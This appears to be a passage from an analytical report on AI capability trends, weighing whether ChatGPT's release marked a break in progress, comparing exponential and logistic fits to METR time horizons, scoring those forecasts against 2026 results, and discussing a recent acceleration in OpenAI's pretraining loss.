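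Another forecaster used METR's frontier models to see how much the break date depends on individual results. The method was to delete a random fifth of the models, refit a line with one bend, and repeat this a few thousand times:

| Percentile of fitted break dates | Decimal year | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 2023.00 | start of January 2023 |
| 25th | 2024.14 | late February 2024 |
| 50th | 2024.31 | late April 2024 |
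| 75th | 2024.35 | early May 2024 |
| 95th | 2024.36 | mid-May 2024 |

In most of the samples, the estimated break falls in the first half of 2024, but in about one in twenty it falls at the start of 2023 or earlier, close to ChatGPT's release. This spread understates the uncertainty, because any two samples share most of their models and so their results differ less than results from new data would.

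The revised time horizons also point to a late change. METR estimates a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The figure for 2023 onwards is weak evidence of a break at ChatGPT's release because it includes the fast progress of 2024 and 2025. Leaving out just the 2023 models shortens the doubling time by a third.

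Other measures start too late to test for a break in November 2022, though they are consistent with a change in 2024 or later. Krakauer combined five benchmarks into a single score for 19 models and found that its growth sped up around mid-2024, but this is only weak support because the score comes from raw percentages. The series that Jaffe and Sherburn tested begins with GPT-4, and its break in December 2025 is separate and much later.

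Some histories of AI still date a new era from ChatGPT. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the launch to the birth of a species and notes that the product reached 100 million users within two months. The paper's own chart of capability has a break in April 2024. The two dates are compatible if the new era is one of public use, but the number of users is not evidence of a change in test scores.

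### A placebo test on ChatGPT's month

In *Coupled-NeuralHP*, Rafe and Das (2026) ran a placebo test that included November 2022. They measured AI innovation by monthly counts of AI patent documents in the United States, and the public response to it by Google searches for 20 terms such as "machine learning" and "ChatGPT". The test used no benchmark scores.

The test treated each month of 2022 as a possible break. Four months contained a milestone: the release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, the White House's AI Bill of Rights, and ChatGPT. The other eight served as placebos. For each month, the test checked whether separate models for the year before and the year after predicted better than one model for both years.

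ChatGPT's release month scored −3.71, ranking 11th of 12. A negative score means that splitting the data made the predictions worse. The top month was February 2022, a placebo. Milestones averaged −2.09, close to the placebos' average of −2.26.

The result counts against a sharp break in patents and searches in November 2022, but it has little bearing on capabilities. Patent documents usually appear long after the work they describe, and the data end in December 2023, so most patents from any research that ChatGPT inspired would appear too late to be included. The candidate months are also so close together that their two-year windows largely overlap. Rafe and Das call the analysis exploratory. They add that, by a separate measure, the relation between patents and searches shifted most at ChatGPT's launch.

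### ChatGPT as a delayed cause

The case that ChatGPT caused a break is stronger if its effect was delayed. The November 2022 launch showed that a chatbot could attract a huge market, but companies then had to raise money, hire researchers, buy chips and train new models. That could reasonably take a year to eighteen months, which would put the effect between late 2023 and mid-2024, about when the breaks occur. GPT-4 came out only 15 weeks after ChatGPT, too soon for investment prompted by the launch to have paid for much of its development.

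Competition at the frontier fits this timing. OpenAI held the record on Epoch AI's index from March 2022 until February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4, and Google set a record that May. But competition was not new, since DeepMind, Google, and Microsoft with Nvidia had all held the record in the winter before GPT-3.5. Having more competitors also raises a running maximum through luck alone.

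The main weakness of this account is that the delay can be chosen after seeing the data. Someone who had expected an effect after six months could extend the delay to eighteen. The evidence would be much better if a forecaster had specified the delay in 2022.

The main rival explanation is a change in training methods. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. In Epoch AI's comparison of trend curves, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on three of four measures. All three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning, whereas more money should have improved a wider range of skills.

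*METR Time Horizons* links the faster pace since 2024 to rising spending on reinforcement learning. It predicts that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable fraction of computing budgets and can no longer expand so quickly. Whether growth slows then will help test this explanation.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helps make a chatbot follow instructions, is unlikely to have caused a break. OpenAI had already used it for InstructGPT in January 2022, and that model scored about the same as Gopher.

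Timing is also a problem for the reasoning explanation. Epoch AI's best estimate puts the break five months before the release of o1-preview, and its interval also ends before that release. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also puts the break several months before reasoning models. Some of this gap could come from fitting joined lines, which might make a sudden jump in September look like a bend in spring.

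The non-reasoning models provide a better check. On average they improved less than half as fast as reasoning models, but their progress also sped up sharply. In Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, the highest score among them rose by only 0.3 points in the almost one year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then by 11 points in the next year.

This favours a broader cause, such as investment, better data or earlier use of reinforcement learning. Some observers already suspected that Anthropic had used reinforcement learning to improve Claude 3.5 Sonnet at programming. The calculation also depends on GPT-4's uncertain score and on starting the faster period at Claude 3 Opus, which was chosen with hindsight.

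### Evidence that could separate the causes

Records of training compute would be a good first check on whether bigger training runs explain the acceleration. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates how much capability rises with training compute. By its average estimate, compute alone could explain the acceleration in its data only if compute's yearly growth factor became about seven times as large, for example rising from 4-fold to 30-fold. For individual model families, the estimated increase needed in that factor ranges from about five to seventeen times. If the factor rose much less than that, bigger training runs cannot be the whole explanation, though investment could still have contributed by paying for more research.

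Developers could also run the same models with reasoning switched on and off. If the scores without reasoning stayed on the slow trend of 2023, reasoning would account for the acceleration. If they also rose faster from early 2024, something else must have contributed. Tests in fields where software cannot easily check the answers would also help, because reinforcement learning should have had less effect there.

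To test the original hypothesis, researchers would need scores for more models from 2020 to 2022 on the same tasks as GPT-4. With several models released before ChatGPT and a few from the gap, they could tell whether GPT-4 continued an existing trend. OpenAI has withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so some of this evidence may be impossible to get now.

The two explanations can both be true, so even good data might not favor one over the other. The money and competition that followed ChatGPT may have led to the work on reasoning models. A curve fitted to scores cannot show that ChatGPT was the underlying cause. To show that, a forecaster would need evidence from budgets and research plans that the work would otherwise have come later.

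### Verdict

The evidence for a break on 30 November 2022 is very weak. METR's time horizons are consistent with a jump between March 2022 and March 2023, but can't be used to date it more precisely. Epoch AI's index shows only an ordinary gain over the same period.

A lasting acceleration within a year of ChatGPT's release is unlikely, since both series grew slowly between GPT-4 and early 2024. This evidence is weaker because it comes from so few models.

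It is plausible but unproven that ChatGPT's release sped up AI progress after a delay. There is moderately good evidence that progress sped up in 2024, and spending and competition after the release could have contributed. There is more direct evidence that reasoning models and reinforcement learning contributed, although they do not fully explain why progress in other models sped up too.

The scores are also compatible with ChatGPT having had no effect on the trend, but they include too few models from before 2023 to detect a modest effect. A forecaster has no good reason to add a break at November 2022 to a curve.

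## Forecasting from a fitted curve: the 2026 dispute over AI time horizons

METR's time horizons have become the main test of whether a fitted curve can forecast AI progress, although we cannot use them to date a break in 2022. In 2025, METR extrapolated an exponential trend. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted S-curves to almost the same data and argued that growth might soon level off. We can now check both forecasts against newer models.

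### METR's exponential

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the time horizons of 12 frontier models from 2019 to 2025. The slope implies that horizons doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. The line fitted very closely, with an R² of at least 0.96. A hyperbolic curve and a straight line through the horizons themselves both fitted poorly.

Kwa and colleagues considered more flexible curves, including a logistic curve and a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon itself grows exponentially. They decided against fitting them because they had only 12 models and expected extra parameters to overfit. The horizons also showed no sign of levelling off, so they thought it essentially impossible to predict when a plateau would come, if ever.

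This is a good reason to summarize the data with the exponential, but a weaker reason to forecast with it, because if the data don't show where a plateau would occur, an early one is still possible.

The trend implied that AI would reach a time horizon of one working month (167 hours) around mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Kwa and colleagues calculated the interval by varying the tasks, the models and the details of the method. The interval doesn't account for future changes in the trend or for whether the tasks resemble real work, which they considered the main sources of uncertainty. They found that o3, one of the latest models, was significantly above the trend line (p = 0.006). If the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 continued, AI could reach the one-month horizon in 2027 or even late 2026.

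### One logistic curve, then a product of two

Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve with a free ceiling to data from 15 record-setting models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint fell on 6 June 2025. They write that METR had also fitted such a curve and found a midpoint far in the future. In its appendix on alternative curves, METR gives no such date and argues only that the data could not determine one.

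Logistic fits tend to place the midpoint less than six months before the last observation while growth is still speeding up, so such a midpoint is weak evidence of a slowdown. The paper doesn't state the curve's ceiling, but refitting the curve to METR's original horizons for the same models gives about 210 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 162 minutes, had already reached 77% of that.

Their second model divides capability into two parts:

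horizon = γ1 · base · (1 + γ2 · reasoning)

The base term represents what a model can do without reasoning, and the reasoning term represents the quality of its reasoning. Each term rises from 0 to 1 along a logistic curve in the release date, except that the reasoning term is zero for models that do not reason. γ1 sets the scale, and γ2 sets how much reasoning can lengthen the horizon. If γ2 were 9, fully developed reasoning would make the horizon ten times as long.

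The model is based on the idea that base capability grew quickly until bigger training runs became too expensive, and reasoning then kept the overall trend going. The fitted midpoints are 21 November 2024 for the base term and 6 June 2026 for reasoning, which was four months after the paper came out. The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

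### How the scale decides which curve wins

Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their mean squared error in minutes:

| Curve | Fitting method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | Least squares on minutes | 27 |
| Product with logistic terms | Maximum likelihood on task results | 204 |
| METR's exponential | Least squares on log minutes | 340 |
| Product with spline terms (flexible curves) | Maximum likelihood on task results | 512 |
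| Product with exponential terms | Maximum likelihood on task results | 2,875 |

The single logistic has a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But all these errors are in-sample, meaning they were measured on the same AI models used to fit the curves, and only the single logistic was fitted to minimize the quantity in the last column.

A product with exponential terms can match METR's curve almost exactly by making the reasoning contribution negligible, so it would have done at least as well if both fits had minimized the same error. In the bottom row, its error is instead more than eight times as large. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the fitting method as well as on the shape of the curve.

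Measured in minutes, more than 90% of the exponential's squared error comes from the four latest models, from o3 onwards. Refitting both curves to METR's original horizons shows what happens to the rest:

| Model | METR's estimate | Single logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | 0.0005 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 36 seconds | 2 seconds | 73 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 5.4 minutes | 30 seconds | 4.3 minutes |
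| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 162 minutes | 162 minutes | 130 minutes |

The logistic curve underestimates GPT-2's time horizon by a factor of about 4,000, though the error is tiny in minutes. The curve fits progress since 2024 well but earlier progress very badly. The exponential fits the whole period reasonably well but falls below the data at the end, the part that matters most for a forecast.

### The theorem on products of logistic curves

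Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem to explain how a series of S-curves can look exponential. They consider k technologies, each following a logistic curve σ with a growth rate of 1 and a ceiling of 1. The midpoints are evenly spaced at α, 2α and so on up to kα, with α at least 2. Overall capability is the product

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

where x is time. The theorem describes three periods:

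- Before time 0, f grows like exp(kx), to within a factor of five.
- Between time 0 and the last midpoint, f is roughly exp(−(α/2) · (k − x/α)²).
- After the last midpoint, f stays between 1/4 and 1, so growth is almost over.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The logarithm of a logistic curve rises at a rate of 1 well before the curve's midpoint and at a rate near 0 well after it. The growth rate of the product is therefore roughly the number of technologies that have not yet reached their midpoints. With three technologies, this rate falls from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0.

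Ge and colleagues describe the middle period as continued exponential progress, although they add that the rate declines. On a log plot, the slope in that period is k − x/α, which falls steadily. A pure product of logistic curves can only slow down on a log plot, because the second derivative of ln σ(z) is −σ(z) · (1 − σ(z)), which is always negative, and the sum of several such terms is also negative.

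METR's data instead show growth in time horizons accelerating. In its January 2026 revision, METR found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, but only 89 days for models released since 2024. A pure product of logistic curves cannot reproduce this acceleration.

The model that Ge and colleagues actually fitted can bend upwards, because it multiplies the base term by 1 + γ2 · reasoning instead of by reasoning alone. While reasoning is weak, this factor stays close to 1 and adds almost no growth. As reasoning strengthens, the factor climbs, and its curve on a log plot steepens until the factor reaches the square root of its final value. For example, if reasoning eventually makes horizons 100 times as long, this curve steepens until reasoning has made them 10 times as long.

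The theorem therefore describes a different curve from the fitted one. It shows that a product of S-curves can grow for a long time before levelling off, but not that AI has followed such a product or is near the product's last midpoint. Both versions must level off because each contains a fixed number of technologies.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that their model builds in a plateau unless major breakthroughs happen, and that predicting breakthroughs takes knowledge of the field. They also say that the multiplicative assumption needs much more testing and that using two components is a simplification. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

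The later version for the International Conference on Machine Learning has a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract has the same modest aim and also calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

### Scoring the forecasts

The single logistic failed almost immediately. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, twice the estimate for GPT-5.2. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 in December, but it was not among the 15 models. Its horizon of about six hours was already well above the curve's ceiling.

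METR's original exponential also did badly. The table compares three forecasts that someone could have made using data up to November 2025. The third starts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and uses METR's 89-day doubling time.

| Forecast | February 2026 | April 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 3.0 hours | 3.2 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Exponential through all 15 models | 2.9 hours | 3.5 hours | 8 hours |
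| Exponential at the pace since 2024 | 5 hours | 8 hours | 47 hours |
| METR's estimate | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | 16 hours (Claude Mythos) | up to 27 hours (public models, new tasks) |

In February, the logistic curve and the long-run exponential gave almost the same forecast, and both were too low by about a factor of four. The Opus 4.6 result is therefore evidence against the logistic curve's ceiling, but not evidence for METR's seven-month doubling time. The forecast based on the pace since 2024 came closest on all three dates, though it was too low in the spring and too high in November.

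The product model lasted a little longer. It was close to the long-run exponential until July, so its forecasts for February and April were also several times too low. The paper doesn't give the model's ceiling, but the midpoint of the reasoning term, 6 June 2026, allows a rough estimate. The long-run exponential was at about 4.4 hours on that date. The reasoning term could at most double afterwards, and the base term had little growth left, so the ceiling was probably no more than about 10 hours, which Claude Mythos passed in April.

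METR's figures come from three sets of tasks, which makes the scoring less exact. The first revision raised GPT-5's horizon from about 2.3 hours to about 3. If the logistic curve's ceiling rose in proportion, it would be about 4.6 hours, just below the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 (5 to 66 hours). The curve fails more clearly on Mythos, whose horizon was more than three times the adjusted ceiling.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) produced the November figures in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is much closer to METR's estimate for the period since 2024 than to the original seven months. The new figure of 27 hours is not comparable with the 16 hours for Mythos, because the two are on different scales and the 27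 hours covers only public models. Dividing one by the other would suggest a much slower recent pace.

The latest estimates are also very noisy. Lee explains that METR can't put an upper limit on a model's horizon without tasks that the model fails. The longest tasks in the older set take people about 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Longer tasks would help, but at METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, having one programmer complete a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000.

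This noise makes it hard to tell whether progress sped up again in early 2026. It is a much weaker defense of the logistic curve, because even Becker's lower figure of 8 hours is more than twice the curve's original ceiling.

### How long trends last

Scott Alexander uses this failed forecast as an example in his Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that every exponential must eventually level off but objects to assuming that it will do so just when someone is analysing it. His other examples include solar power forecasts that repeatedly predicted growth was about to slow, and United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates stabilizing.

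Alexander says the best way to predict a plateau is to understand the process behind the trend. For example, an engineer could have worked out that ramjet aircraft would reach a maximum speed of about 3,500 km/h. For forecasters who don't understand the process, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far.

The calculation assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. If it began seven years ago, it will end within the next two years only if at least 7/9 of its life is already over. The chance of that is 2/9, or 22%. In general, the chance that it lasts at least x more years is 7/(7 + x), so it has even odds of lasting at least another seven years.

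The forecast from Lindy's law depends on when the trend started. Alexander counts from 2019, but progress probably sped up in 2024. If we treat the faster pace as a separate trend that is two years old, the law gives a 50% chance that it will end within two years. Lindy's law is a reasonable warning against expecting an immediate plateau, but it doesn't provide a way to choose which trend to apply it to.

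The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes nearly the opposite complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He compares people who extend METR's chart to someone who sees a baby double its weight in four months and expects it to keep doubling until college. He also lists limits that AI might run into, such as energy, chips and problems where software cannot check the answers.

Marcus and Alexander disagree less than it seems. Both think the exponential will end, and neither gives a date. Marcus's list would be more useful for forecasting if he estimated when each limit would start to slow progress.

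### Success rates and real work

Marcus also objects that METR's headline figure requires a success rate of only 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter, but these horizons doubled every 204 days, almost the same pace as at 50%. The stricter standard therefore delayed the trend without flattening it. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a fivefold difference is a delay of about eight months. Marcus's objection is strongest at success rates of 95% or 99%, but METR had too little data to measure horizons at those levels.

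His other main objection is that METR tests only software tasks. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that many of these tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. Kwa and colleagues found that AI did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar pace to tidier ones, although even their messiest tasks were tidy compared with most real projects. METR reports in one of its research *Notes* that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code that passes the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified.

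The most direct evidence comes from data from inside OpenAI and Google, which Naam (2026) used in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to estimate horizons at 80% success on real work. Extending METR's trend with Epoch AI's capability index gave a horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. That was 133 times the estimate for OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the estimate for Google.

These ratios probably exaggerate the gap between METR's tests and real work, because the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation. METR's own November result was up to 27 hours at 50% success. If the 80% horizon remains about a fifth of that, it is a little over five hours, which is still about 27 times Naam's figure for OpenAI.

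Naam also argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than the forecasts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for AI agents on the company's own research tasks, grouped by how long the work would take a person. Drawing a straight line through the log-odds for the two groups gives a rough horizon at each success rate:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
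| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, but the horizon at 80% hardly grew. Agents became much better at long tasks, but by this estimate they did not become much more reliable on short ones. The 80% figures are very uncertain because they come from extending the line far below two hours. If they hold, Naam could be right about reliable work while METR is right about the trend at 50%.

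A forecast of METR's time horizon therefore doesn't predict how much work companies can hand over to AI. Predicting that requires a separate time-horizon series, measured at the success rate the work needs.

### Making a forecast that others can score

None of the three curves in the forecast table was good enough to use alone. A forecaster who averaged the logarithms of their predictions with equal weights would have predicted about 11 hours for November 2026, which is too low by a factor of 2.5. The logistic curve was too low by a factor of 8 and the long-run exponential by a factor of 3.4. The fast exponential was off by a factor of only 1.7, but few people could have known in advance to choose it. The range from 3 to 47 hours would have been the most useful part of the forecast because it showed how little the data constrained the prediction.

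The curves should also allow for new waves of progress, since fixing the number of waves assumes that no more will come. Suppose a forecaster expects an advance as important as reasoning about once every four years, at random times. The chance of at least one in the next two years is then 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39%. The forecaster could give that much weight to renewed growth and the rest to a plateau. The rate of one every four years is a guess, as is the assumption of no new waves.

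A forecast also needs a date and a precise definition of what counts as the result. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher revised a forecast for the end of 2026 after only a few months, because they no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks by then. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to that threshold, but it uses new tasks and covers only public models, so it doesn't clearly show whether the revision was right.

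A better forecast would specify the set of tasks, the success rate, which models count, and what happens if the evaluator changes its method. It would give an 80% interval as well as a central estimate. The logarithm of the horizon is the natural scale for scoring, because a forecast of 10 hours is then equally wrong if the measured horizon is 5 hours or 20. One result is little evidence of whether a forecaster's intervals are too narrow, but after 20 forecasts, about 16 of the 80% intervals should have contained the measured horizon.

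### A current test: pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* published the company's record of pretraining loss, a new series on which to try this. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. On OpenAI's current test data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the latest models less than 0.8.

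In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. The best-fitting break was in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year after, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown.

These losses are relevant to the product model of Ge and colleagues because they measure something close to its base term. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was hardly better on this measure than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Time horizons grew enormously in those years, which supports the idea that reasoning and other later training drove progress while base models stalled. But the product model also assumed that the base term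 would keep levelling off, and in 2026 the loss began to fall quickly again.

The factor of seven may make the change look bigger than it was. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which is about 0.08 a year if we date GPT-3.5 to March 2022. The recent pace is only about twice that. The early line is shallow because it averages that year with the long stall afterwards.

The choice of models matters too. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, scored about the same as GPT-5.5 from 2026. A series of record-setting models would therefore show more progress before the break and less just after it. He adds that a change in tokenizer (the software that splits text into pieces for the model) could have distorted the comparison, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible.

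Even if the acceleration is real, it may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. That would make the steep fall a one-time catch-up. OpenAI's explanation is partly consistent with this. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the company mainly credits long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly the automation of research. But OpenAI also thinks AI could bring many more advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

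These explanations imply different predictions. If the new pace continues, the loss will fall by about 0.16 between December 2026 and December 2027. If OpenAI has finished catching up and returns to the old pace, the loss will fall by about 0.02. The difference is larger than the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so one year should be enough to distinguish them, as long as OpenAI keeps publishing results on the same data. A result in between would fit either a catch-up that is still fading or a smaller lasting acceleration.

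Anthropic's data may help sooner. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The timing of any change in pace can be compared between the two companies even if their loss levels can't. If OpenAI was only making up for its own delays, there is no reason to expect Anthropic's curve to bend in February 2026.
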